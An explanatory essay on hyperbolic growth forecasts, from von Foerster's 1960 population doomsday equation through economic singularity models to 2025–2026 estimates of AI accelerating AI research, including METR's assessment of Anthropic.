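The formula tracked world population well for three decades. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) covers an essay on the paper in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who says the formula consistently beat conventional projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. Umpleby, a scholar who has collected the replies to the paper, wrote one himself in 1987, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the formula at the halfway point in 1994. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says it fell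 behind around 1993. The two accounts barely conflict, because the formula and the UN estimates cross at about that time.

A comparison of growth rates could have shown by 1980 that the doomsday equation was failing, even though the population total was still on schedule in 1990. World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to ABC News figures in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The equation required only 1.6% that year. The actual rate then fell while the required rate kept rising, and they crossed during the 1970s. The population stayed ahead of the equation for almost twenty more years only because of the lead it had built up.

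### How firm was the date?

The choice of 13 November was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The fit gave 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, which is a range from 2021 to 2032. That margin assumes that the equation has the right form and that the 24 estimates are good. In *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blogger invites readers to adjust the parameters by hand, and notes that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17.

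As a check on the stability of its prediction, the 1960 paper claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the population figures of their times. Birchenall's counterexample is an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolates from Neolithic growth and expects today's population by the year 1000. The prediction therefore depends on the starting point, and the paper's examples all come from the period that the curve fits.

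The equation also had to fail well before 2026. The highest national birth rates on record are around 55 births a year per thousand people. If the whole world had matched them and nobody had died, the population would have grown by 5.5% a year, and from about 2009 the formula requires faster growth than that. By mid-2025 it requires the population to double in nine months, the length of one pregnancy. On the day before the infinity it gives about 62 trillion people, with two square metres of land each. As with any hyperbola, the date of the infinity only set a limit on when some other process had to take over.

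### Why growth slowed

That other process was a fall in births. Much of the growth before 1960 came from better medicine, sanitation and food production, which let more children survive, as Newsbomb's *Ο κόσμος θα τελειώσει σε δύο εβδομάδες, Παρασκευή και 13* (2026) explains. Once fewer children died, families began to have fewer children, and contraception and the move to cities contributed to the decline. In the same article, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen concludes that von Foerster was right about the past but wrong about the future.

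Von Foerster's group had considered birth control and proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level. They calculated that in 1960 it would have to cut the birth rate by about half. The world's birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level without any central mechanism. The population is still growing, by less than 1% a year, because death rates have fallen as well.

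The feedback loop in the equation depends on better technology producing more people, who then produce better technology. The loop broke because better technology has instead produced richer people with fewer children, in rich countries since the nineteenth century and later in most others. For this reason, the blogger Scott Alexander treated von Foerster's date as a cancelled singularity in an essay read on the SSC Podcast (2019).

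When the date arrived, the coverage was mostly amused. Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026) reported that TikTok viewers had proposed that a Microsoft Outlook outage might count as the end of the world. Writers disagreed about how serious the paper had been. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) had credited von Foerster with "earnest and scholarly equations". The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026), points out that von Foerster was also a stage magician. He reads the paper as a trick with a serious purpose, in which sound mathematics leads to an absurd conclusion that would make people look at population growth. That seems right about the title, but the joke depends on readers seeing that the conclusion is impossible, and the equation fit the data well enough that people went on checking it for decades.

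### Solomonoff's infinity point

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modeled the growth of intelligent machines instead of human population. He treated the machines as additional members of the research community. A fixed yearly budget buys machines, the machines speed up research, and the research makes the next machines cheaper, so the same budget buys more of them. Under his assumptions, the community's capacity becomes infinite at a finite time, which he called the "infinity point".

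A simple series shows how this happens. Suppose researchers need 24 months to double the speed of their machines, and that the machines do all the research. At twice the speed they need 12 months for the next doubling, then 6, then 3. The total is

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48 months

After ten doublings the machines are about a thousand times faster, and a day and a half remains before the infinity.

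The result assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the waits are 24, 18, 13.5 months and so on, and growth reaches infinity after 96 months instead of 48. If each takes twice as much work as the last, every wait is 24 months and growth never reaches infinity.

The infinity point also disappears if any step has a minimum length. If a new generation of chips takes at least a month to manufacture, the waits between doublings run 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 months and so on, and growth becomes exponential, with a doubling every month. Solomonoff expected his equations to stop holding as the infinity point approached.

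### Ten thousand years of world output

Economists have looked for the same pattern in longer records. In 1993 Michael Kremer tested a model against estimates of world population going back to one million BC. The model assumes that each person has some chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention, so a larger population makes faster technical progress. Better technology then feeds more people. If this is right, the population's growth rate should be roughly proportional to its size, and over most of his data it was.

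Kremer also found a test that doesn't depend on curve fitting. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island off from one another. By about 1500, the regions with more land and people had more advanced technology, with the Old World first and Flinders Island, where the inhabitants had died out, last. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though there are only five regions and they differed in more than size. Kremer's full model doesn't reach infinity, because he assumed that people have fewer children once they become rich enough.

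Total output can grow faster than population, since people also become richer. Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues found that world output from the year 1 to 1973 closely fits a curve that goes to infinity in about 2005. On that curve, output grows by about 6% a year in 1973, close to the actual rate. By 2000 the curve's growth rate is more than 30% a year, while actual growth was less than 5%.

In 2018 Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to two lists of evolutionary and historical milestones, one of which was the Modis list that Kurzweil had used. The curve reaches infinity in 2029 for that list and in 2027 for the other. Korotayev interprets these dates as an inflexion point and doesn't expect anything to become infinite. He thinks the pace of change had already begun to slow in the 1970s. The objections to Kurzweil's milestone chart apply to both dates.

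David Roodman handled uncertainty most carefully, in a 2020 study for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He fitted a growth equation with random shocks to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The shocks produce a range of possible futures, and the median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman calls infinite output impossible but thinks the result shouldn't be dismissed. He takes it as a sign that the economy is unstable over long periods and might some day shoot up or collapse.

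A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* criticizes Roodman's model for treating shocks as independent of one another, because periods of fast or slow growth tend to persist. Since the world has had about forty years of relative stagnation, the commenter expects more of it and would move the model's date at least 20 to 40 years later.

Robin Hanson interpreted the same kind of data without using a hyperbola. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he described an economy with two modes of growth. In the slow mode, people's impatience limits investment, since they want a good return before they will put off spending. In the fast mode, only the amount of available wealth limits investment. He thought the world might switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half. In a 2000 paper, he fitted world output over two million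 years with three successive exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing about a hundred times faster than the last. He concluded that this "weakly suggests" a further mode within a century, with output doubling in days.

A few successive exponentials, each faster than the last, look much like a hyperbola when the data are sparse, but the two patterns imply different forecasts. A hyperbola keeps accelerating and reaches infinity at a specific date, while a sequence of exponentials can stay at its present growth rate until another invention on the scale of farming or industry. The early data aren't good enough to distinguish between them. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out that estimates of population and output from before modern times are often little better than guesses, and argued that they give little reason to favor a smooth acceleration over one or two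 sudden jumps.

These models agree about what has happened since. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world output accelerated greatly over the previous 10,000. His explanation also accounts for von Foerster's failure. For most of history, more output led to more people, more capital and more technology, but since birth rates fell, more output has stopped leading to more people. An infinity could return to these equations only if something else took people's place in that process, and Davidson asks whether AI could.

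### Quiggin's knife-edge

Cheap computing is not enough to speed up an economy. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) assumed for the sake of argument that computing power would keep doubling every two years, and described two possible results. In one, computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost. Spending on them shrinks towards nothing, and the economy's growth soon depends on the sectors that aren't improving. In the other, digital methods take over one industry after another, and each industry then improves as fast as computing does. Quiggin's example was communications, where annual productivity growth rose from 4 or 5% to about 70% around 1990.

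Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage increase in the amount people buy when its price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, total spending on computing rises as it gets cheaper, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy; if it is below one, the share falls. Growth stays at its usual 3% or so only if the elasticity is very close to one, which is why Quiggin called the situation a knife-edge.

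He thought the elasticity was a little above one and might stay near that level, because many problems may be like weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computation. A reader of his blog objected that the elasticity is a symptom rather than a cause. If computers can do almost everything, the reader argued, demand for them will be elastic. Measuring the elasticity today is therefore a useful check on what computers can do now, but it is limited as evidence about the future.

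Quiggin also noticed that a small chance of the second outcome has a large effect on an average forecast. Suppose growth over the next ten years has a 99% chance of being 3% a year and a 1% chance of being 70% a year. The average forecast for output at the end of the ten years is then about two and a half times what it would be if 3% growth were certain, though the most likely outcome is still 3% growth.

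### Nordhaus's two mechanisms

Nordhaus, who measured two centuries of progress in computing, turned this kind of argument into a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). The paper separates tests of what people buy from tests of how firms produce it.

On the demand side, Nordhaus starts from an idea of the economist William Baumol. Products get cheaper in industries where productivity rises quickly, and relatively more expensive in industries where it hardly rises, such as live theatre. If people keep buying the more expensive products, those take up a growing share of their spending and overall growth slows, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. If people shift their spending strongly towards the cheaper products, growth speeds up, which Nordhaus calls "growth euphoria". But even if people spent everything on information products, consumption could grow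 only as fast as the industry that makes them.

Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumption between 1929 and 2012 and found that those with the fastest price falls tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which fits "cost disease" rather than "cost euphoria". Six information-technology categories together gained share, but demand for them was not consistently elastic. The overall effect on growth was tiny, about −0.1% a year.

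On the supply side, growth could rise without limit because computers and software can help to make more computers and software. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with information capital as information capital gets cheaper. If a firm spends equal amounts on labour and computing, and the price of computing then halves ten times, computing's share of the firm's spending rises to 85% with an elasticity of 1.25 but falls to 20% with an elasticity of 0.8. In the second case, the firm spends mostly on labour, which hasn't improved.

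In the first case, almost all production eventually comes from information capital. The growth rate of output is then

h + s·c·e^(ht) − δ

where h is the yearly rate at which the capital improves, s is the share of output that people save and invest, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and c is a constant. The middle term grows exponentially, so output follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's computing curve. Nordhaus calls this a singularity, but because it has no infinite date he needs a threshold, and he chooses the point at which the economy grows by 20% a year.

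Nordhaus also ran a simulation with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then rises extremely steeply after about 70 years. Wages soar too, rising by 200% a year in year 80, because output grows much faster than labour's share of it shrinks. This does not fit well with his description of the singularity as the point where people become economically superfluous. At his threshold of 20% growth, labour in the simulation still earns about a fifth of all income.

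### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus then asked whether the American economy showed the signs that his supply-side model predicts.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the US data showed | His verdict | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms can easily substitute capital for labour (elasticity above one) | close to one, and impossible to tell apart from it | ambiguous | none |
| Productivity growth is rising | it peaked in the 1950s and then fell | negative | none |
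| Capital's share of national income is rising | up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | positive | about 2100 |
| Capital is growing faster than output | the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | negative | none |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | rising, though the share of computers themselves has recently fallen | positive | more than a century away |
| Hidden gains from computers show up as faster productivity growth in other industries | no broad acceleration up to 2014 | negative | none |

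The productivity test uses data from the economist Robert Gordon, among others. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon measured total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. It averaged about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. During the internet boom, from 1994 to 2004, it recovered to 1.0%, then dropped to 0.4% in the following decade. Gordon argues that growth slowed because electricity, the combustion engine, running water and other great inventions changed daily life in ways that can happen only once. His figures are hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's claim that the pace of innovation in general doubles every decade, though they don't rule out comparable inventions in the future.

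The last test in the table addresses an objection from Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who thought official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus agrees that they miss some of it, such as improvements in mobile phones. But if businesses had been buying much better computers than the statistics record, their productivity should appear to have risen for no visible reason, and it hadn't.

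The projected dates have much weaker support than the test results. In the simulation, growth reaches 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%. Nordhaus extends the trend since 2000 in a straight line, from about 40% to 80%, and arrives at 2100, give or take 20 years. He also reports that the trend since 1990 is only about 0.2 points a year, and at that rate the same rise would take 200 years. In his own model, the share tends to rise faster over time, because capital accumulates faster as growth rises. If the model is right, a share now rising half a point a year would probably reach 80% before 2100. The 80% threshold has no special meaning if the model is wrong. He adds that part of the measured rise may come from housing or from errors in the data.

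The published version, Nordhaus (2021), still concludes that the singularity is not near. According to the summary in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, the paper also looks at the price of capital goods, which is falling only slowly outside computing, and at wage growth, which is slowing when an approaching singularity should make it speed up. One commenter there complained that Nordhaus relies on a fairly short run of data and a very specific model of technological change.

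The tests mainly show that this process was not under way in the years they cover. They are weaker evidence about whether the elasticity could change later. Nordhaus discusses a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which machines take over old tasks while people invent new ones that machines can't yet do. He thinks superintelligent machines could take over tasks faster than people invent them, by automating the work of automation. If so, past data on how firms replaced labour with computers would be a poor guide to the future, because those computers still needed people to run them.

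### What later data add

American growth since then hasn't come near his threshold. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that real output stayed on trend from 2002 to 2024 and grew by more than 3.5% in only two years: 2004, during the housing boom, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. This counts against anyone who expected computing to have lifted growth by now, and Kurzweil conceded in his 2024 book that productivity was a puzzle for his thesis. It is weaker evidence about the coming decades, because growth in Nordhaus's simulation also stays unremarkable until late in the process. Capital's share of income should move earlier, so it is the better series to watch.

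Others have applied von Foerster's method to new variables. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, the blogger Cam Pedersen fitted a separate hyperbola to each of five measures of AI progress, and only one measure curved towards a finite date. Finding one such curve among five series is not very surprising. A stronger test would be to publish the curve now, with the growth rate it requires in each coming year, and reject it when the actual rate falls behind, as world population growth did about fifty years before von Foerster's predicted doomsday.

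## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Better technology no longer leads to more researchers, as it did in von Foerster's equation, but AI could restore that link because a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow. AI research is the natural place to look for this effect, because AI would be improving itself, as in Good's argument. Researchers can now estimate some of the quantities for which Good had no data, and AI companies report how much their models help to build the next ones.

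### When software improvement feeds itself

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a system can do with a given amount of computing, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. A common model is

growth rate of A = c·R^a·A^(−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, twice the effort makes software improve twice as fast, and if researchers duplicate one another's work, a is lower. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

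While people do all the research, software (A) can improve at a steady rate only if research effort (R) keeps growing to offset the rising difficulty. At that steady rate, A grows a/b times as fast as R. The ratio a/b is r, the returns to research. When effort grows steadily, cumulative effort grows at the same percentage rate, so r is also the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

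Now suppose AI systems take over the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c·A^(a−b)

The growth rate rises as software improves only if a is larger than b, which means r is above 1. This is the hyperbolic equation from the first section, with e = a − b.

If a = 1.2 and b = 1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the total is

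6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + 4.0 + … = about 46 months

and the equation reaches infinity then. If a = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

| r (with b = 1) | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 months | 6.9 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |

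Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient in every row, so even the slowing case involves a lot of progress. The rows are hard to tell apart early on, because the second doubling differs by less than a month from one row to the next.

### Estimates of r

Economists have good evidence that b is usually above zero. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research to keep progress steady. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result in its model of AI progress. Its lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

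Bloom's result counts against runaway growth when the number of human researchers is fixed, but r can still be above 1, as it was for chips. The eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites amounts to about four doublings, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same years, so r, the number of doublings in output per doubling of research effort, was about 5. This didn't cause runaway growth because better chips automated only a little of the chip designers' work.

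Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1 for AI software. They use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, so that reaching a given level of capability takes a third as much computing as it did the year before. They assume that research effort, which combines staff and computing, grows at the same rate. Both numbers are uncertain, because other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency go as high as tenfold and companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research budgets. When r is near 1, a small error can change the forecast from a slowdown to an explosion, or the reverse.

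Two papers from 2025 express more confidence that the loop could run away. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI systems able to do all the work of AI research could set off extremely fast progress even without more chips. They compare the recent rate of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in research effort behind it. They conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, meaning that r, in the notation above, could be above 1.

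In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate AI progress after AI takes over AI research, with computing power held fixed. They separate the initial speed-up from the returns to research, which determine whether progress then speeds up further or slows down. Davidson and Houlden expect a significant acceleration, though smaller than the most dramatic forecasts, and say that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly influence their results.

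These two papers' estimates aren't independent of each other. Davidson and Houlden say both draw heavily on figures Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. The figures also come from a period when people did the research and their computing budgets kept growing, so the papers have to assume that a ratio measured under those conditions would still hold if AI did the research with a fixed number of chips.

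*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the software loop from two others, in which AI improves chip technology or increases how many chips factories produce. Those two loops could continue after the software loop stalled, but they would probably be slower because someone has to build the factories.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

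AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 to train the final versions of its models and most of the rest to run experiments. If AI systems produced ten times as many ideas but the number of computers stayed the same, most of the ideas could not be tested right away.

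Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried to account for this when estimating r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to an automated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they assumed that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and labour for the other third. Doubling the labour without adding computers then raises research effort by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. The exponent a falls to a third of its value, so in the example above it drops from 1.2 to 0.4, and each doubling takes 52% more time than the last instead of 13% less. On their figures, the correction puts the effective returns well below 1.

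This is a strong objection to the fastest scenarios, but the size of the correction depends on how far careful thinking can replace experiments. The formula assumes a fixed trade-off between the two. If a more capable AI could choose better experiments or get the same information from smaller ones, the loss would be smaller. Otherwise, research would stall sooner than the formula predicts. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the trade-off from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive. Eth and Davidson find possible workarounds for both expensive experiments and the months it takes to train a new system from scratch, though someone would still have to show that these work.

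There is another reason to think that better software needs more computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that AI algorithms have improved faster at large scales than at small ones, by about 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs and 1.5 times for small runs. Some improvements may therefore be worth little without more computing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which T is training computing:

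capability = min(A, T)·T

If T stays at 100, capability rises with A until A reaches 100, and then stops at 10,000 however good the algorithms become.

They also offer the counterargument that researchers may have discovered algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. With a fixed amount of computing, researchers might have looked for and found different improvements. The historical record can't settle this, because AI companies have never had to work under that constraint for long.

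### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent observed

So far the model has assumed that AI does all the research. At present people do it with AI's help, so Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that also covers partial help. They ask whether growth in AI capabilities would speed up without any increase in outside inputs such as staff and training computing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity at a finite date. The acceleration happens if the product of three numbers is above 1:

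returns to research × extra research effort from more capable AI × extra capability from better algorithms

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. They take the first number as 1 and the third as 6.5, from the past relationship between index scores and training computing. The product is then above 1 if each point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Two successive versions of the AI model Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, differ by one point.

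The estimate of the actual gain per point compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. It assumes that AI gave engineers roughly no help then. Staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude, later estimated that a newer model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loops were not strong enough to sustain acceleration on their own.

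Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and its result changes with another estimate from their paper. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But they consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the observed figure is only about 4%, below both thresholds. They also think the gain has been rising, so the average over 16 points could understate it for the most recent models.

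Even if the product passed 1, it might not stay above 1. If AI can improve only some parts of a system, progress looks fast at first and then stalls on the rest, as in Thorstad's example of the algorithm with a slow tenth. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI could improve very quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimizing code, while improving less at other tasks the economy depends on.

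### Time horizons and the capabilities index

Two public series track how fast AI models are improving. One is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to models, and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

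The measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR also had few long tasks, and it attributed the upper end of its estimate for this model, above 20 hours, to limited data. It has since added long tasks, but by May 2026 it was warning that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, just as the best models were reaching that length. Without enough hard tasks, a test can't show whether progress is still accelerating.

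Code that passes a test also isn't always usable. METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI agents' code changes that passed a standard test. In July 2026 METR introduced another measure, the expenditure horizon, for the point at which an AI agent becomes more expensive than a person. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the first results left out the three newest leading models. Cost matters to the feedback loop because an AI researcher that costs as much as a human one doesn't increase the amount of research a fixed budget can buy.

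METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The post checks whether this faster growth is an artefact of METR's choice of coding tasks by comparing it with the Epoch index, which also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024.

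The timing of that acceleration counts against reading it as a sign of AI improving itself. It began about a year before Anthropic released its coding agent. Even in early 2025, the best-known experiment, by METR researchers, found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Progress had therefore doubled in speed while AI was giving researchers little or no help. More money, more computing power and new training methods are likelier causes.

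The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses time horizons to estimate when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That change in his judgement of the threshold brings the date forward by about half a year, at a doubling time of three and a half months. The AI Futures Project says the METR trend has flaws but is still the best single piece of evidence about coding automation.

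The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), added methods based on AI's effect on productivity and on company revenue. The group moved its dates slightly earlier and became somewhat more confident. Even an automated coder would not necessarily complete Good's loop, because a company could automate all its programming and still rely on people to decide which experiments to run.

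### What AI companies report about themselves

Outside groups produce time horizons and Epoch's index, which measure what models can do. Most figures on how much the models help with AI research come from the companies that build them.

| Self-reported series | Company | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level by spring 2026 | quantity of code |
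| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Anthropic | 4 times as high with Claude Mythos Preview | opinion |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat people | Anthropic | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for the models of 2025 | choices within AI research |
| Share of research computing used to run AI for internal coding | OpenAI | up 100-fold in six months | resources spent |

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures how much code people add, not how good it is. Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless argues in one of its notes that, on standard economic assumptions, an increase this large makes it plausible that coding agents alone more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

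OpenAI's 100-fold increase must have started from less than 1% of its research computing, since a share can't exceed 100%. Cunningham and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to OpenAI's researchers, which is reasonable because the company could have used those chips for something else. But the figure measures an input to research. If the same progress now takes more resources, then returns to research are lower than they appear from staff numbers alone.

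Surveys have a longer record of problems. When METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, but METR's *Featured Research* says there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models. METR concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including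 internal tests and monitoring.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR, an outside group that could see some of this internal data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's training and computing records and test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published the results on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

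METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on tests in one year as in the previous two.

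The confidence interval leaves out part of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 times, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed. It falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster by comparison.

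Much of the evidence comes from models that the public can't use. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and including newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the analysis without those models' scores.

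METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from Anthropic expanding its training compute faster than before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Lorica notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If one takes the 80% estimate and the 1.9-fold speedup at face value, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI, which means that AI made its progress about 1.6 times as fast.

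This is far less than Anthropic's staff perceived. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and an individual's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because if labour is one-third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, even a real twelvefold gain in labour raises total effort only 2.3 times.

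Anthropic's researchers still did most of the directing and used the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that AI would soon make larger contributions on its own. METR also found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

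This finding bears most directly on r, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but it was hard to say exactly how much.

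METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models. It has also been willing to contradict Anthropic, which counts in its favour. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but concluded that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and thought, from reading the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic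 would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against that policy.

### Why a faster trend isn't yet a closed loop

METR's assessment is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research in at least one company. It doesn't show that the speedup can sustain itself, because AI could double the pace of research once and then give smaller and smaller gains.

Suppose software efficiency used to double every 12 months, and AI help cuts this to 6 months. If r is 0.8, the next six doublings take 6, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1, 10.4 and 12 months. The pace takes more than three years to fall back to where it started, and until then the company can truthfully report that it is improving its software faster than before AI helped. An observer in the first year would see that the pace had doubled, as METR did.

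Outside inputs also grew over the period METR studied. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, the world's stock of AI chips more than threefold, and the computing used to train models four- to fivefold. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing, but that doesn't mean progress would continue if computing stopped growing, which is the case that claims of self-sustaining acceleration are about.

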